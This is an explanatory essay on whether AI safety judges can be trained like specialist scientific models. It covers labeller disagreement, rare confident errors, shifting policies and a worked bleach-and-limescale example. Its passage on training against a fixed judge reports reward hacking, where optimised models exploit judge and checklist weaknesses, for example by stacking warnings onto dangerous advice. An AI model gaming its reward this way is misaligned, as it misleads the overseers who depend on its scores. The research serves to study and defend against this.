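AstroSage and ether0 are language models that developers trained further on a field's papers or problems. AlphaFold, a different kind of model that Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 laboratory-measured structures and the sequences of related proteins. It could never hold a conversation or follow written instructions, so its developers had no general abilities to preserve. They could also check its predictions against laboratory measurements, as the organisers of a blind contest did in 2020 using structures that had not yet been published.

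AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow model can excel when it has plenty of measurements to learn from. But it had no general abilities to lose, so it offers little evidence on whether a general model can become a specialist without damage. The closest equivalent among safety judges is a small classifier that only outputs labels. It has no general abilities to lose either, but it learns from people's verdicts, which are much less reliable than measured structures.

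The analogy depends on six conditions, which the two scientific models meet much better than a safety judge does.

| Condition | AlphaFold | AstroSage | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the answers? | Yes, by measuring the protein | Mostly, against published results | Mostly against people's verdicts |
| Do the people who supply the answers agree? | Closely | Usually, on exam-style questions | Often not |
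| Is the knowledge written down? | Yes, in public databases | Yes, in papers and textbooks | The hazards are, but the acceptable level of risk often isn't |
| Does the subject stay the same? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| What does a rare error cost? | Usually a failed experiment | Usually a wrong answer that someone can look up | Possibly an injury |
| Does anyone gain by changing the inputs? | No | Rarely | Yes |

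### Checking the answers

Software can count the atoms in a molecule that ether0 proposes, but most safety verdicts have no comparable automatic check, and Alloula and colleagues assume that there is no single correct answer. Researchers could in principle measure harm by counting the people hurt after following a chatbot's advice. But serious harm is rare and often happens much later, and giving people dangerous advice as an experiment would be unethical.

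Developers both train and test a safety judge on human verdicts. If the labellers share a mistake, the judge can learn it and still get a perfect score. The labels are more trustworthy if qualified people reach the same verdict independently, but qualified people often disagree.

### How much labellers disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same scoring guide, which covered eight factors of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable.

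Psychiatrists agreed least on replies about suicide and self-harm, where a safety judge's mistakes matter most. Their scores also differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different priorities, including safety above all, keeping the person engaged, and attention to culture. Averaging can't resolve these disagreements. If one psychiatrist scores a reply 1 because it is reckless and another scores it 5 because it keeps a frightened person talking, the average of 3 represents neither view.

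Clinicians agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk, with three rating each conversation. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77.

The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. Clinicians can agree on that more easily than on whether a reply was good overall. But all six worked for the same company, trained together on the form and received feedback during the study. The result shows that experts can learn to apply one set of rules consistently, but not that they would have written the same rules.

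Results from larger datasets fall between these two. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and they agreed on 85.5%. Most of that agreement was on items both would allow. On the 12,475 items where at least one person chose another action, they agreed about 68% of the time.

Giving labellers the exact rule doesn't remove the problem. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each item in a sample after reading the rule it might break. Their individual verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests but only 72.6% for chatbot responses. A language model produced the labels, so some mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

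The right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes:

- **Labellers misunderstand the task.** They may judge the user's request when they should judge only the answer. Better training and checking can fix this.
- **The safety policy is vague.** A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote it. The developer has to rewrite the rule.
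- **Labellers have different values.** Clearer wording won't make them agree, so someone has to decide whose view the judge will apply.

Taking a majority vote hides all three causes, and the last two are hard to separate in practice because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

### What the literature contains

AstroSage learned from papers reporting astronomers' findings. Safety has a literature too, but it mostly covers hazards. Toxicology papers give the dose at which a substance becomes poisonous, and clinical guidelines describe the warning signs of suicide. A safety judge can learn these facts the same way AstroSage learned astronomy.

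Published work helps much less in deciding what a chatbot may say. Bentley and colleagues found no universal guidelines for how a chatbot should respond to suicide risk. They built their form from research, clinical guidelines and professional advisories, then revised it after feedback from clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The finished rules fit in a prompt, and continued pre-training is a poor way to teach a few pages of rules, especially if the organisation expects to edit them.

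### A subject that changes

Astronomers revise their theories, but most of what a textbook said about stars ten years ago is still true, whereas safety policies can differ between two services at the same time. Alloula and colleagues give the example of violence and drug use, which a journalist may need to describe accurately but a general chatbot may have to avoid. Requests about alcohol are acceptable in some countries and not in others.

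A specialised model can cope with change if it adapts to new information it is given. Safety judges only partly did so. They used explanations of new slang well, but often kept applying their old rules after the safety policy changed. A new discovery may make part of an astronomy model's knowledge out of date, whereas reversing one safety rule can make thousands of a judge's training labels wrong at once.

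### Rare errors

AstroSage-70B answers about 11% of its test questions incorrectly, which is tolerable for an astronomer who checks important facts. Similarly, a biologist will usually test an important AlphaFold prediction in the laboratory. But a safety judge's verdict often takes effect immediately, because the user sees the output as soon as the judge passes it.

An average score can also hide which mistakes a judge makes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability of a label. They treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93. On a public test with 267 harmful answers, Jev's confident errors were all of the more dangerous kind. It confidently passed 30 of the harmful answers and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

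A second judge would have caught only some of these errors. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of the same 30 answers and WildGuard passed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been unrelated to Jev's, it would have confidently passed only about 3. Raising the threshold for a confident verdict to 0.99 reduced Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but it also increased the share of all answers that a stronger judge would have to check from about 19% to 63%.

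### Training a model against a fixed judge

Users reword harmful requests and outputs to get them past a safety judge, whereas the light from a star doesn't change to exploit an astronomy model's mistakes. The same thing can happen without a malicious user if a developer uses the judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, because training then favours whatever scores well, including bad answers that the judge overrates.

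Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early, careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many tests they needed, so they used a 6B reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller models, called proxies, to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

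One of their methods, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They found that the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original model's answers. The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, quality peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers and improves the gold score by 1.0. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives $d\approx3.16$ and a gain of only 0.66, even though the proxy score is higher.

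Random noise in the proxies doesn't easily explain why the gold score fell. Under simple assumptions, noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never decline. The proxies probably made more errors as the answers became less like the ones in their training data.

Larger proxies and more training data helped, but the benefit of extra data grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

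$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If $K$ isn't the limit, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 17%. The formula matched their experiments closely, with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from labelling the model's new answers during training.

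Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with current judges. They trained a 7B Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, rewarding it for each checklist item that a judge considered satisfied. Three stronger models from different companies, not used in the training, checked the results.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score kept rising while the stronger models' score levelled off. In medicine, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the checklist items the judge had newly credited at first, and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to credit an item with two requirements when the answer met only one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a constant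 difference in strictness between judges can't make one score fall while the other rises.

A stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, prevented most of these errors but exposed a weakness in the checklists. The three reference models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the checklists, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised false or unnecessary claims. The use of models as reference judges and the single training run per setting limit this evidence, but a safety policy could fail in the same way. If it rewards every warning in a reply, a chatbot can score well by adding many warnings to dangerous advice.

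A fixed safety judge sometimes works as a reward. Lee and colleagues trained two models with 7B to 8B parameters against Jev and used Qwen3Guard to look for harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. When the reward was Jev's probability, the rate of these answers fell in all 11 runs, though the fall could have been chance in four of them. In one run with Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of the answers to harmful requests.

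When the researchers reduced the same probability to a yes or no, the rate rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A yes-or-no reward carries less information, and in 92% of the groups of eight answers to a harmful request, every answer received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from comparing them. Both models trained this way still resisted HarmBench's attacks better than the original, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

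The size of these changes is uncertain. Two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two of the runs with the probability reward. Of the answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, their final labels marked only 13.3% as harmful. The labellers' agreement with each other was just 0.21, where 0 is chance. Even so, a judge that supplies the reward shouldn't also measure success. For this reason, the Qwen Team avoided using Qwen3Guard to evaluate the chat model it had trained against Qwen3Guard.

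### The best case for the analogy

A safety judge's task is easier in one respect than that of the model it checks, because it only has to recognise a limited set of problems, not write a useful answer. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that weak models can therefore judge a stronger one. They had three weak models, chosen from a pool of six, vote on each response. For some of the chatbots they tested, a response that at least two judges flagged was up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as an average response. They recommend the method for deciding which responses need a closer look, but caution that it isn't a complete safeguard.

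Bentley and colleagues provide more direct support, finding that a general model agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81 when it used the same form as the clinicians. This suggests that a model can judge even a sensitive subject well when experts have turned their knowledge into specific questions. However, nobody had fine-tuned the model for the task, so the result supports writing good rules more than training a specialist.

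The comparison is strongest when a verdict depends on a technical fact. A judge can't identify a dangerous drug combination without information about how the drugs interact, and specialist training can provide that information. The same applies to many chemical hazards, which come from reactions between ordinary substances.

### Judging a cleaning tip

Suppose a user asks a shop's chatbot how to remove mould and limescale from a shower. The chatbot answers, "Spray the mould with bleach, add limescale remover on top and leave both for ten minutes." None of these words is alarming, and the user means no harm. But limescale removers are usually acidic, and acid releases chlorine gas from bleach. In a small, closed bathroom, the gas can injure the user's lungs.

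To reach a verdict, the judge has to answer several questions:

| Question | Kind | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when these products mix? | Factual | Chemistry and product labels |
| Could the gas injure someone in a closed bathroom? | Factual | Toxicology |
| How likely is the user to follow the advice? | Factual, but hard to measure | Studies of users |
| Does the safety policy cover accidental harm? | What is permitted | The written safety policy |
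| How much risk is acceptable? | What is permitted | Whoever is responsible for the service |

The output is unsafe under a shop safety policy that prohibits advice likely to injure customers, but not under one that covers only deliberate misuse, such as help with making weapons. Two judges, each correctly applying one of these policies, can therefore reach different verdicts even when they agree completely about the chemistry.

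The reverse can also happen. The shop would want its chatbot to say "Never mix bleach with limescale remover, because they release chlorine gas", even though this warning depends on the same chemical fact. A service with a strict ban on describing how to produce toxic gases might block it.

Alloula and colleagues write this split as

$$f(x\mid s)=g(h(x),\,s)$$

Here $x$ is the text and $s$ is the safety policy. The first step, $h$, identifies the type of harm and its severity. The second, $g$, applies the policy to that description. The two steps aren't fully separate, because calling an injury "severe" already involves a judgement. A developer can reduce this problem by defining severity in observable terms, such as whether the injury would need medical treatment.

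Oesterling and colleagues used a similar split to model how individual labellers decide. Their software marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, a text contains, but does not classify the text as harmful or harmless. For each labeller, they fitted simple rules that turn these concepts into a verdict. When language models acted as the labellers, the rules predicted their verdicts with more than 80% accuracy, which means that much of the difference between labellers can come from how they weigh the same content.

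For the shop, separating chemical knowledge from safety policy makes errors easier to fix. The developer can ask the judge what happens when the two products mix. If the answer is wrong, specialist training or retrieval from product labels may help, as with any other gap in chemistry. If the judge correctly identifies the chlorine but still passes the advice, more chemistry training won't help, and the developer needs to clarify the safety policy or train the judge to apply it.

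### Disputed labels in science

This contrast arguably overstates how settled science is. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, in which agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. They also cite an analysis of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. A specialist model trained on those diagnoses would learn from labels as disputed as many safety labels. Scientific knowledge also changes, and medical guidelines sometimes reverse earlier advice.

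Training against a flawed judge is also a problem outside safety. The checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues used were for medicine and science, and ether0 learned to pass its software checks with unstable molecules.

The objection is right that the conditions don't separate science neatly from safety. Psychiatry meets some of them poorly, and a narrow safety rule such as "don't reveal a customer's address" meets several of them well. But more evidence can settle some scientific disputes, but not disputes about values. If two psychiatrists disagree about a diagnosis, later symptoms may show which was right. If two managers agree that some advice will injure one user in a million but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable, further measurement won't resolve their disagreement.

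This difference sometimes makes safety judging easier. A company can settle a disputed rule by making a decision, whereas astronomers have to measure the distance to a galaxy. The company can then train its labellers to apply the rule consistently, as Bentley and colleagues did with their clinicians. But the resulting judge is an expert in that company's rules, so another company can't assume its verdicts will be right for a different service.

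Specialised scientific models have the same limit when people use them to make decisions. A medical model may predict that an operation has an 80% chance of relieving a patient's pain and a 2% chance of causing paralysis. Better training on medical data can improve those estimates, but it can't determine whether the patient should accept the risk.
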